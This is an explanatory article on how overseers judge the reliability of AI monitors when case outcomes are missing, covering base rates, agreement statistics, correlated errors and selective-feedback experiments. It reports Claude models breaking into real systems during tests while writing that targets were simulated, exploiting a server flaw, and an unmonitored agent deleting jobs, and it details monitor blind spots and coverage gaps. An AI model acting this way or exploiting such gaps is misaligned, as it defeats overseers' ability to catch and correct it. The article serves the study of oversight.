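# How operators learn to trust or distrust AI monitors when no reliability feedback exists

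## Operators, AI monitors and missing feedback

An AI monitor is an automated system that watches a process, or another AI system, and raises an alert when it detects a problem. A person, the operator, decides what to do about the alert. To decide well, the operator needs some idea of how often the monitor is right, and the obvious way to learn this is to see how earlier alerts turned out. In many jobs, records of those outcomes do not exist or cover only some cases. This raises the questions of how people form beliefs about a monitor's reliability without such records, and which kinds of feedback correct those beliefs when they are wrong.

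One such operator works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Employees there use Claude as a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands by itself and leaves a transcript of its work. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a second Claude model that monitors this agent. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands for actions that conflicted with what people wanted. It raised on the order of 10,000 alerts a week. Another model filtered out common kinds of false alarm, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

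A true alert might concern something like the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The researcher can open a transcript and read the commands, which can settle whether the alert was right. The researcher learns much less about the alerts that the filter discarded and the transcripts that raised no alert. Nobody reports back on the discarded alerts, Anthropic had not evaluated the filter, and most of the transcripts without alerts go unread.

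Neither the monitor nor the employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic worries about. This could mean that no such action had occurred or that the monitor had missed it. Anthropic argues for the first explanation on the grounds that affected users would probably report a good share of the most serious incidents anyway, but that argument does not rely on the monitor's results.

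### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain real misbehaviour. The base rate, the share of all cases with a real problem, is then 0.1%. If the monitor's hit rate is 90%, it flags 90 of the 100 bad transcripts and misses 10. Suppose its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, is only 1%. Because 99,900 transcripts are harmless, the monitor still raises 999 false alerts.

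| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real misbehaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, which here is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Someone who works through the alerts will find that about eleven in twelve are false alarms. The monitor is still useful, because an alert raises the chance of misbehaviour from 0.1% to about 8%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to about 0.01%.

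Positive predictive value depends on the base rate as much as on the monitor. If 10,000 of the 100,000 transcripts were bad, 91% of the same monitor's alerts would be right; if only 10 were bad, less than 1% would be. Published numbers show the same effect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a simple text classifier that detects false successes, cases in which an AI agent reports finishing a task that it has not finished. When the classifier flags the most suspicious 10% of runs on tau2-bench, a test built from simulated customer-service work, it catches 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags are right. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes and that the false-alarm rate was a little over 5%. The classifier misses a larger share of problems than the monitor in the example and has five times the false-alarm rate, but its alerts are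 right six times as often because the problem it detects is far more common.

Hit rate and false-alarm rate have to be read together, because an engineer can push up the first by lowering the alert threshold, and the second then rises too. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a monitor (or a person) separates real problems from harmless cases whatever the threshold. The formula is

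d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Behind it lies the assumption that the monitor's suspicion scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless cases and one for real problems; d′ is the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations. For the monitor above it comes to 1.28 + 2.33, or 3.6. Now raise the threshold until only 0.1% of harmless transcripts trigger an alert. At the same d′ the hit rate drops to about 70%. The operator would get some 170 alerts instead of 1,089, and 41% of them would be right, at the price of 30 misses instead of 10.

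A monitor can have a high hit rate and still barely distinguish samples that warrant an alert from those that do not. In one test in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert on 90% of the samples that warranted one and on 88% of those that did not, which gives a d′ of about 0.1.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief or attitude about how dependable the monitor is, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the monitor's output determine one's decision, and researchers measure it from what people do. Trust and reliance don't always match. An overseer (an operator whose monitor watches an AI system) with 1,089 alerts and one free afternoon may leave the other 98,911 transcripts unread without thinking highly of the monitor. An overseer who rates the monitor as excellent may still open every transcript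 because a mistake would be serious.

Reliance also includes both compliance with alerts (acting because the monitor alerted) and reliance on silence (not acting, or not checking, because it did not). Some alarm researchers use "reliance" only for the second. An operator can be right about one and wrong about the other because they depend on different cells of the table.

How much of either is warranted depends on the effort of checking and the harm from missed misbehaviour, as well as on error rates. Suppose reading a transcript takes one unit of effort and always uncovers and stops any misbehaviour in it. Opening alerts is then worthwhile if one undetected case of misbehaviour would do harm equivalent to more than about 12 units of effort. Opening silent transcripts is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed about 9,900 units. Between those figures, the overseer should open every alert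 and leave silent transcripts unread, even though most alerts are false. Suspending the agent on an alert alone, without reading the transcript, is a more drastic kind of compliance, and it would stop harmless work eleven times out of twelve.

Calibrated reliance means relying on the monitor as much as its reliability warrants, and in the cases where it does. Overuse is relying on it more than that, and underuse is relying on it less. An overseer who suspends agents at every alert overuses the monitor, unless false suspensions do very little harm. An overseer who takes the absence of alerts as proof that nothing happened also overuses it. One who gives up on the alerts after 20 false ones in a row probably underuses it, because with a positive predictive value of 8%, 20 random alerts are all false almost a fifth of the time.

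Anthropic reports something close to this last case among its own staff. Its coding tool usually asks the user to approve any command that is not on the user's allowed list, and these requests work like alerts with a very low positive predictive value. The company judges the human review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It thinks the likely reason is that reviews almost never turn up anything malicious, so users stop being careful. This is the company's explanation, not a measurement. If it is correct, users are right that nearly all the commands are harmless, but they are no longer careful enough to catch the rare one that is not.

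A monitor's silence is also ambiguous because the monitor may have examined the case and correctly found no problem, examined it and missed a problem, or never examined it. The third possibility is common when monitors check only a sample of cases. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one of Anthropic's monitors covered 25% of the consequential actions from common coding agents but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic.

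Faults can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, for eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off both a filter for dangerous biological content and the log of what the filter would have flagged. A later review of the stored conversations flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from people testing the safeguards, and the review found no worrying misuse in those 62. The eleven months were therefore fairly harmless, but an operator could not have inferred this from the absence of flags, because the monitor was not running.

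### How feedback goes missing

Outcome feedback means learning, case by case, whether the monitor or one's own decision was right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give several reasons why people may not get it. Developers may not tell users how well a model performs. The truth may take a long time to emerge, as it does with long-term investments. Sometimes the decision prevents people from learning the truth, as when a college rejects an applicant and never learns how they would have done there. Each of these gaps leaves the operator with different evidence, and the 100,000 transcripts can illustrate the differences.

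With no feedback on any case, the operator sees only 1,089 alerts and 98,911 transcripts without one. A monitor that flagged transcripts at random, at the same overall rate, would produce the same totals while catching about one of the 100 bad ones. Lu and Yin found that people still form opinions of a model without feedback, and that they rely on how often it agrees with them in cases where they feel sure, a habit known as the agreement heuristic.

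Selective feedback covers only some cases, typically those the operator acted on. The Anthropic researcher gets roughly this kind of feedback. An overseer who investigates all 1,089 alerts will know the positive predictive value exactly but nothing about the 10 misses. The same 90 true and 999 false alerts could have come from a stream with 1,000 bad transcripts, in which case the monitor's hit rate would be 9% rather than 90%. Reading transcripts that raised no alert would eventually distinguish the two cases, but at 20 a week the overseer in the original example would need about nine and a half years, on average, to find the first miss.

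A filter between the monitor and the operator can make selective feedback misleading. By August 2026 Anthropic's researchers were reading about 50 cases a week, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the filtering stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but, in two of the company's evaluations, also lost most of the true positives. If a filter like that were added to the example and lost half of the true alerts, about 45 true alerts and 5 false ones would reach the overseer. The overseer would find nine in ten of them correct and have good reason to be impressed, even though the system as a whole would now miss 55 bad transcripts instead of 10.

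Delayed feedback arrives after the operator has settled into a way of working. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, but it explained in a later assessment that its search for relevant transcripts had missed a set. Staff came across that set only in August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. For seven months, the available evidence on that case had looked the same as if there had been nothing to report.

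People can discover a miss sooner if it causes damage. The same security blog describes an agent, running outside Anthropic's monitoring, that people found out about because it deleted a large number of computing jobs. But misses that cause no damage can stay hidden. If only 2 of the 10 misses in the example break something, the operator will eventually count 2 misses and 90 hits, and estimate the hit rate at 98% instead of 90%.

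Aggregate feedback is a summary figure with no case-by-case results. The monitor in the example gives the right verdict on 98,991 of the 100,000 transcripts, so its developer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. An operator who took this to mean that 99% of alerts are right would overestimate the true share by a factor of twelve. A monitor that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate. Separate figures for hits and false alarms are more useful, but they may come from cases other than the operator's own. For example, the 91% hit rate that Anthropic gave for its transcript monitor in February came from 187 synthetic transcripts.

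Often the only feedback is another person's judgement, which may be wrong. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), clinicians assessed the same patient alerts. Pairs of clinicians in one group gave the same answer to the first question in only 61% to 73% of cases. Their kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.45, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If a reviewer of the 1,089 transcript alerts wrongly cleared a fifth of the true ones and upheld 5% of the false ones, the operator would hear of 122 confirmed alerts. That suggests a positive predictive value of 11%, which is close to the real 8%, but the operator could not tell from it that 50 of the 122 confirmed cases were harmless.

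Reviewers of AI agents face an extra difficulty because the transcript contains the agent's own account of what it was doing. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because the models wrote in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation. In the later assessment, after rerunning the models from different points in the transcripts and examining their internal activity, it concluded that this reasoning was biased and the behaviour reckless, and it regretted treating the models' statements as evidence of what they believed. An overseer grading a misalignment monitor against the company's verdicts would have marked an alert on those transcripts as doubtful in July and as correct a few weeks later.

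## What can be inferred about a monitor when the truth is unknown

The first thing an operator learns about a monitor is usually how often it raises an alert, and this number is compatible with almost any level of reliability. Even a monitor that flags transcripts at random can match the alert count of the one in the example, because the count is a sum of two parts that the operator cannot see separately:

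alerts = (hit rate × bad transcripts) + (false-alarm rate × harmless transcripts).

The operator knows the total number of alerts but not the hit rate, the false-alarm rate or the number of bad transcripts. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, counts the possibilities in a test of ten cases. Before anyone sees the verdicts, there are 286 possible combinations of real problems, correct alerts and correct silences. After the operator sees four alerts and six silences, 35 remain, because zero to four of the alerts may be right and zero to six of the silences may hide a problem. By the same calculation, 1,089 alerts and 98,911 silences leave about 108 million combinations.

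An operator who watches the alert count over time still can't tell whether a rise comes from more bad transcripts or a higher false-alarm rate. If the number of bad transcripts doubled to 200, the monitor would raise 1,178 alerts instead of 1,089, but a rise in its false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.09% would have almost exactly the same effect.

The alert count is more useful if the operator knows the base rate from another source. If 5,000 of the transcripts were bad, a monitor with 1,089 alerts could not have a hit rate above 22%. If only 100 were bad, at least 989 of the alerts would be false, but the hit rate could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

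### Comparing the monitor with one's own judgement

An operator who judges some of the same cases can compare verdicts. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied how people do this with advisers in a laboratory task, and the arithmetic behind their experiments applies equally to monitors. Suppose the operator is right with probability a and the monitor with probability b. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the operator gets wrong than on any others. Both are right with probability ab. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers are the same answer. So

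agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

An operator who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate monitor on 66% of cases (both right on 63%, both wrong on 3%) and with a 60% accurate monitor on 54% (42% and 12%). Someone who treated agreement as accuracy would underrate both monitors and see a 12-point gap between them instead of the real 30. This happens because a mistaken operator disagrees with the monitor when it is right and agrees when it is wrong.

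Solving the formula for b removes the distortion:

b = (agreement + a − 1) / (2a − 1).

With a = 0.7, agreement of 66% implies that the monitor is 90% accurate, and agreement of 54% implies 60%. But the operator has to know a, and without feedback people may know their own accuracy no better than the monitor's. An operator who is right 70% of the time but believes it is 80% will estimate the two monitors' accuracy at 77% and 57%. One who believes it is 60% will estimate the better monitor's accuracy at 130%, an impossible result that at least shows something is wrong. The formula fails if the operator is only guessing (2a − 1 is zero), because a guesser agrees with every monitor half the time.

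The estimate is also noisy. An operator who learned the right answers would need 36 cases to measure the better monitor's accuracy with a standard error of 5 percentage points, while one who could use only agreement would need about 560.

When real problems are rare, even a perfect estimate of accuracy can mislead. Suppose an overseer reads all 100,000 transcripts with the same error rates as the monitor, a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, the two agree on 98.0% of transcripts. The overseer would agree more often, on 98.9% of transcripts, with a monitor that never raised an alert. The formula correctly ranks that monitor as more accurate (99.9% against 99.0%). The overseer would learn more by counting shared alerts. The overseer and the original monitor would both flag 91 of the same transcripts, whereas a monitor that raised the same number of alerts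 (1,089) at random would share only about 12 with the overseer.

Operators are also surer of some judgements than of others, which can help them judge a monitor. Suppose the operator, who is right 70% of the time overall, is right on 90% of clear cases and guesses on the unclear ones, which are equally common. The unclear cases add only noise. On the clear cases, the operator agrees with the better monitor 82% of the time and with the worse one 58%, a gap of 24 points instead of 12. About 92 clear cases, or 185 cases in all, are then enough for the 5-point standard error.

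Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do something similar by giving partial credit. An adviser who agrees gets credit equal to the judge's own probability of being right, and one who disagrees gets the remainder. When the judge is 90% sure, agreement counts 0.9 and disagreement 0.1, while a pure guess counts 0.5 either way. In the example, the better monitor would score 63% on average and the worse one 53%, so the ranking is right, though both scores are still too low. The method only works if the operator is right more often when feeling sure.

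### When the operator and the monitor make the same mistakes

Operators and monitors often read the same material, so the same things can fool both. Suppose the agent gives an innocent-sounding explanation in 10 of the 100 bad transcripts, and both the operator and the monitor believe it but catch the other 90. They then agree on all 100 transcripts. If each still caught 90 but their errors were independent, they would agree on only 82 on average, and the monitor would flag nine of the ten that the operator missed. The shared blind spot increases agreement, which gives the operator more reason to trust the monitor, but it also increases the number of bad transcripts that neither catches from 1 to 10.

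This kind of agreement could have occurred in Anthropic's three incidents of July 2026. If an overseer and a monitor had both accepted the models' written statements that their targets were simulated, they would have agreed that the transcripts showed no misalignment.

Blind spots usually overlap only in part. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If two reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the bad cases, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both miss is

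p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad cases, 1% of bad cases get past both when ρ is 0, 3.7% when ρ is 0.3, and 10% when ρ is 1.

A monitor that shares its operator's errors can look better than a more accurate one. In one experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung designed four advisers whose accuracy and agreement varied separately, for participants who were right about 70% of the time. The last column below shows the results of the partial-credit rule, using the clear and unclear cases from above and assuming that an adviser's agreement depends only on whether the participant was right.

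| Accuracy | Agreement with participant | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 65% |
| 60% | 80% | 62% |
| 80% | 60% | 59% |
| 60% | 60% | 55% |

Agreement alone cannot distinguish the first two advisers, but partial credit can, because the less accurate one agrees more often when the participant is wrong, and participants tend to be less confident in those cases. However, partial credit still ranks a 60% accurate adviser who shares the participant's errors above an 80% accurate one who doesn't.

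The inverted formula sometimes gives an accuracy that is clearly impossible, such as 125% for advisers who agree with the judge 80% of the time. A judge who is right 70% of the time would agree with a perfect adviser on only 70% of cases, so higher agreement, over enough cases to rule out luck, means that the two share errors or that the judge is better than supposed. At 60% agreement there is no such warning, because the formula gives a plausible 75% for both remaining advisers, although one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%.

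### What disagreement between monitors can prove

Two monitors that watch the same cases provide firmer evidence, because whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 20% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one monitor is wrong on at least 10% of cases. Their accuracies also cannot differ by more than 20 percentage points. If they agree on every case, they are equally accurate, but their accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

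*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) bases a test on this asymmetry. The operator first sets a standard, such as being right on more than half of the real problems and more than half of the harmless cases. The operator then checks, for each possible number of real problems, whether the verdict counts would allow all the monitors to meet the standard. If no number does, at least one monitor falls short.

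Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, tried this on language models that had checked 281 arithmetic answers by another model. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as wrong, so it could have caught more than half of the wrong answers only if at most 53 were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 as wrong and passed the other 47, so it could have passed more than half of the correct answers only if at most 93 were correct, which would make at least 188 wrong. These two conditions cannot both hold, so the alarm goes off.

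According to the answer key, both models failed to meet the standard. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 21 of the 44 correct ones. The alarm could not have shown whether one or both models were at fault, or which one. It also did not go off when the researchers paired either model with Claude Haiku, which did meet the standard.

With a 50% standard, this version of the alarm goes off only if two monitors' alert counts differ by about half of all cases. For monitors that rarely alert, the operator would need a stricter standard. Suppose one monitor flags 1,089 of the 100,000 transcripts and another flags 5,000, and the operator wants hit rates above 50% and false-alarm rates below 2%. The first monitor can meet this standard only if fewer than 2,178 transcripts are bad, and the second only if more than 3,061 are. Both conditions can't hold, so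 the operator can tell without reading any transcripts that at least one monitor fails the standard.

Corrada-Emmanuel's worked test from 2025 has three possible answers instead of two. GPT-4 and the creators of MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots, each graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers by preferring the first, preferring the second or declaring a tie. The creators chose the first 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose the first 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times. If the right answers were 8 firsts, 9 seconds and 8 ties, GPT-4 could be right on at most three of the eight ties, so it would fail a standard of 50% accuracy on each type of answer. The right answers could be divided among the three types in 351 ways. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that for every one of these, at least one grader fails any standard above 46%.

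The counts do not support that figure. If the right answers were 6 firsts, 15 seconds and 4 ties, the graders could have done this well:

| Right answer | Cases | Creators right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Both graders would be right on at least two-thirds of every kind of case, so an alarm set at 50% should stay silent. The real limit is two-thirds, because for both graders to beat it on every kind, there could be at most 5 firsts, 14 seconds and 4 ties, which makes only 23 cases. The method is still logically sound, but it is less sensitive than the paper suggests. Judged by the votes of human experts, both graders missed the 50% standard, and the alarm would not have caught either. The creators were right on one of the four firsts, and GPT-4 on about one tie in seven.

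When the alarm goes off, it proves that a grader has failed only if every case has a right answer. The human experts in MT-Bench agreed with each other about 80% of the time, so some pairs of responses may not have one.

Gorbett and colleagues look for contradictions within each model's answers. They present a model with a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and two models that accept both must share that error. The share of such cases is therefore a minimum for shared error, and it can be calculated without knowing which claim is true. The method misses cases where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no number of unlabelled verdicts can distinguish two models that both do this from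 two models that are both right. In their tests, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the minimum accounted for between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors.

### Estimating accuracy from several monitors

To get an estimate rather than a limit, the operator has to assume something about how errors occur. The simplest case assumes three judges whose errors are independent and who are each as accurate on real problems as on harmless cases. If the operator from before, who is right 70% of the time, works with two monitors that are right 90% and 80% of the time, the operator will agree with the first monitor on 66% of cases and with the second on 62%. The monitors will agree with each other on 74%.

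The agreement formula can be rewritten as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

The three agreement rates then become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve the first monitor and dividing by the third gives 0.32 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.64, which is the square of 2b − 1 for that monitor. The square root is 0.8, so the monitor's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for the second monitor and 70% for the operator, who no longer has to know their own accuracy in advance.

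But 0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 10%. Three judges who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as three who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. To rule out the lower set, the operator has to assume that most of the judges are better than chance, or check some answers.

Real monitors are seldom equally good on real problems and harmless cases, which affects how often they are wrong together. Consider two monitors that each miss 40% of real problems and raise false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, in a stream where half the cases are real problems. Each is wrong 20.5% of the time. If their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 4.2% of cases. If their errors are independent only within each kind of case, both are wrong on 8%, because their misses fall among the same real problems.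 Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues criticise earlier work for overlooking this difference. Their solution estimates hit rates and false-alarm rates separately. Three monitors can produce eight patterns of alert and silence, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, enough to match the seven unknowns: the base rate, three hit rates and three false-alarm rates.

Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known method of this kind in 1979 to estimate the error rates of doctors who had assessed the same patients. The method starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each doctor's error rates. It then revises the guess by giving more weight to the doctors who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, instead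 estimate accuracy from how strongly different classifiers' verdicts vary together. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) adapts the Hui-Walter method from epidemiology, which compares groups with different base rates. With two such groups, two monitors are enough if their errors are independent and each monitor's error rates are the same in both groups.

These methods can work well. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) used both agreement and logical constraints, such as the rule that one item cannot belong to two mutually exclusive categories. Its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies on four real data sets.

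Dawid and Skene's method, like most of the others, assumes that judges' errors are independent given the true answer, but language models' errors are often correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. The panel's unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since Kohli took the majority view of 100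 people as the truth and deliberately included questions that had divided them.

Using monitors from different developers is a limited safeguard, because their models can make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared classifiers that read the internal activity of different models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share did not fall.

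Correlated errors can bias the estimates as well as make them less precise. Suppose three transcript monitors all alert on the same harmless feature, such as any command that deletes a file. They will share many more alerts than random monitors would, and a method that assumes independent errors will treat that feature as the real problem and rate all three highly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a general form of this limit for judges that give scores. It shows that neither the scores nor the disagreements between judges can reveal an error that all of them share, unless there is an outside reference or a further assumption about the errors. An operator's outside reference would be the right answers to some of the cases on which all the monitors agree.

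## Experiments on learning from hidden or partial outcomes

Operators often learn the right answers to some cases, but usually only to the ones they act on. Psychologists have studied this selective feedback mostly with tasks that resemble hiring, because recruiters see how applicants turn out only if they hire them.

In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people stay confident in their judgement even though research kept finding it poor. In their model, people build confidence from experience, according to how often their decisions seem to succeed or fail and how much each result matters. But in hiring, for example, successes can come from a good pool of applicants as easily as from good judgement. If 80% of applicants could do the job, a recruiter who chose at random would see 80% of the hires succeed. The rejected applicants would have succeeded just as often,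 but the recruiter never finds this out, and another hundred hires would only add eighty more successes that look like evidence of skill.

### Filling in the outcomes nobody saw

In constructivist coding, people who never see the outcome of a case fill in the one they expected and then treat it as experience. Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) proposed this in *Constructivist Coding* as an alternative to the idea that people simply forget such cases.

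The two ideas make opposite predictions. Imagine an investor who looks at 240 companies, half of them profitable, and who judges 80% of each kind correctly. The investor picks 96 profitable companies and 24 unprofitable ones, and rejects 24 profitable companies and 96 unprofitable ones. If the investor remembers only the picks, 80% of companies will seem profitable. If the investor also remembers all 120 rejected companies as unprofitable, only 96 of 240, or 40%, will seem profitable. The general rule for someone who fills in every rejection this way is

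believed base rate = true base rate × share of the good cases picked.

An investor who believes that good companies are rarer than they are will probably pick fewer of them next time.

Elwin and colleagues tested this with 64 people who predicted whether companies would make a profit. *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports the design and the numbers. Each company had four features, such as its number of staff, with values from 0 to 10 and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in determining the outcome. Half the companies were profitable. One group of 32 trained on 120 companies and saw every outcome. The other 32 trained on 240 companies and saw the outcome only when they picked the company. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback. The group that had seen every outcome picked 52% of these (95% confidence interval 44% to 60%), and the selective-feedback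 group picked 33% (26% to 41%). The constructivist model predicted 48% and 34%.

Even so, Elwin and colleagues found that selective feedback did not impair performance. This may be partly because the selective group had twice as many training cases, so someone who picked half of them saw as many outcomes as someone in the other group. It may also be because overcautious people lose little accuracy. At a d′ of 2, a person who picks half the companies at the best threshold is right 84% of the time, while one who picks only a third is right 79% of the time, because the extra rejections include many bad companies as well as good ones. An experiment with groups of 32 could easily fail to detect a gap of that size. But picking a third instead of half also raises the share of good companies missed from 16% to 38%. In a job where a miss does much more harm than an unnecessary check, overall accuracy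 would not reflect most of that harm.

Ghaffarzadegan built a simulation to see how such caution could develop. A simulated person gives each case a score, says yes if the score is above a threshold, and adjusts the threshold after noticing a mistake:

change in threshold = (score − threshold) / τ,

where a larger τ means slower learning. With a threshold of 0.5 and a τ of 50, wrongly accepting a bad case with a score of 1.5 would raise the threshold to 0.52. When the simulated person sees every outcome, wrongly accepted cases push the threshold up and wrongly rejected ones pull it down. Starting from −2, it settled near the best value, which was 0.5 in a run with a d′ of 1 and equally many good and bad cases.

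With selective feedback, a simulated person who assumes that every rejection was correct never notices a wrongful one. The threshold therefore never falls, and it keeps rising, but more and more slowly as wrongly accepted cases become rarer. The assumption is wrong in this example, where 31% of the cases rejected at the best threshold are good. Ghaffarzadegan could reproduce the 33% from the experiment with many combinations of skill, learning speed and confidence, so the fit does not show which combination describes real people. With every one of these combinations, the simulated people underestimated how many good cases they had rejected.

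### What people store, and who hides the outcomes

Henriksson, working with Elwin and Juslin, looked more closely at how people remember cases without feedback. Their three experiments belong to the first study in Henriksson's thesis, *Human Rationality Observing or Inferring Reality*. They used a standard model of classification in which people judge a new case by how closely it resembles the ones they remember:

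chance of answering "good" = total similarity to remembered good cases / total similarity to all remembered cases.

A case without feedback would not affect this fraction if people stored nothing for it. If they stored it as bad, it would increase only the denominator, making similar cases look worse from then on. The data suggested that people stored these cases with whatever outcome they had considered most likely.

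The resulting error depended on why the outcomes were missing. People whose own choices limited what they saw underestimated how often the kind of case they were looking for occurred. They were more likely to overestimate this when the environment limited what they saw. Constructivist coding can explain both errors. People skip a case because they expect it to be bad, and then remember it as bad. But if someone else shows them only good cases, they have mostly good cases to compare the unseen ones with, and may fill those in as good too. By the same reasoning, staff who hear only about a monitor's confirmed catches could overestimate how often its alerts are right, and an operator who skips unpromising alerts could underestimate it.

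In *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012), participants weighed several cues in a selection task in which 20%, 50% or 80% of cases called for a yes. Some participants saw every outcome, while others saw outcomes only after saying yes (selective feedback). Those who saw every outcome performed better, but the difference was small after 300 training cases. When the base rate was 50% or 80%, participants with selective feedback said yes less often than those who saw every outcome. At 20%, they eventually said yes about as often but took longer to reach that rate.

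This pattern makes sense if people assume that their rejections were right, because that assumption is closer to the truth when good cases are rare. For someone with a d′ of 2 who uses the best threshold, about 9% of rejected cases are good when 20% of all cases are good, compared with 16% when half are good and 23% when 80% are. But Stewart and colleagues found only partial support for constructivist coding, and their simulations suggested that overconfidence about cases without feedback might be responsible.

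They also tested partial feedback, in which outcomes were missing for some cases, not only rejected ones. At base rates of 50% and 80%, people learned nearly as well as with full feedback. At 20%, where good cases were rare, they learned more slowly and still seemed to be improving after 500 cases. The persistent caution appeared instead when people saw outcomes only after saying yes.

At the base rates of AI monitoring, the same assumption would produce few wrong labels, but it would hide how many bad transcripts the monitor misses. An overseer who assumed that all 98,911 unflagged transcripts in the earlier example were harmless would be wrong about only 10 of them and would estimate the base rate at 0.09% instead of 0.1%. But the overseer would also conclude that the monitor had a hit rate of 100%, and would conclude the same about a monitor that caught only 9% of the bad transcripts.

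### When false beliefs survive

The experiments so far provide little evidence about the false beliefs that people bring to a task. *Living and learning* (Elwin, 2013) examined such beliefs in two recruitment experiments. Participants started with wrong beliefs about which applicants were suitable and could evaluate only the applicants they hired. They hired relatively few people and kept their wrong beliefs when their task was to perform well, but when their task was to learn, they hired more, saw a more representative group, and revised their beliefs.

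A wrong belief can seem to be confirmed when recruiters see only how the people they hire turn out. Suppose 60% of applicants are suitable whether or not they have a degree, but a recruiter thinks that only graduates can do the job. The recruiter hires only graduates, 60% of them do well, and nothing contradicts the belief. The recruiter could discover the mistake only by hiring some people without degrees, which looks like a waste of money to anyone who believes they will fail. Elwin's participants seem to have gone further and treated rejected applicants as if they had turned out to be unsuitable. Those who hired fewer people came to believe that fewer applicants were suitable.

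The findings conflict less than they first appear to. Elwin and colleagues' investors could learn a new rule from the companies they picked because those companies varied enough to show which features mattered. The recruiters who kept their false beliefs had hired too narrow a group to see the exceptions. In both tasks, selective feedback made people too pessimistic about the cases they had turned down, but this did little harm to their performance when they could judge well without knowing about those cases.

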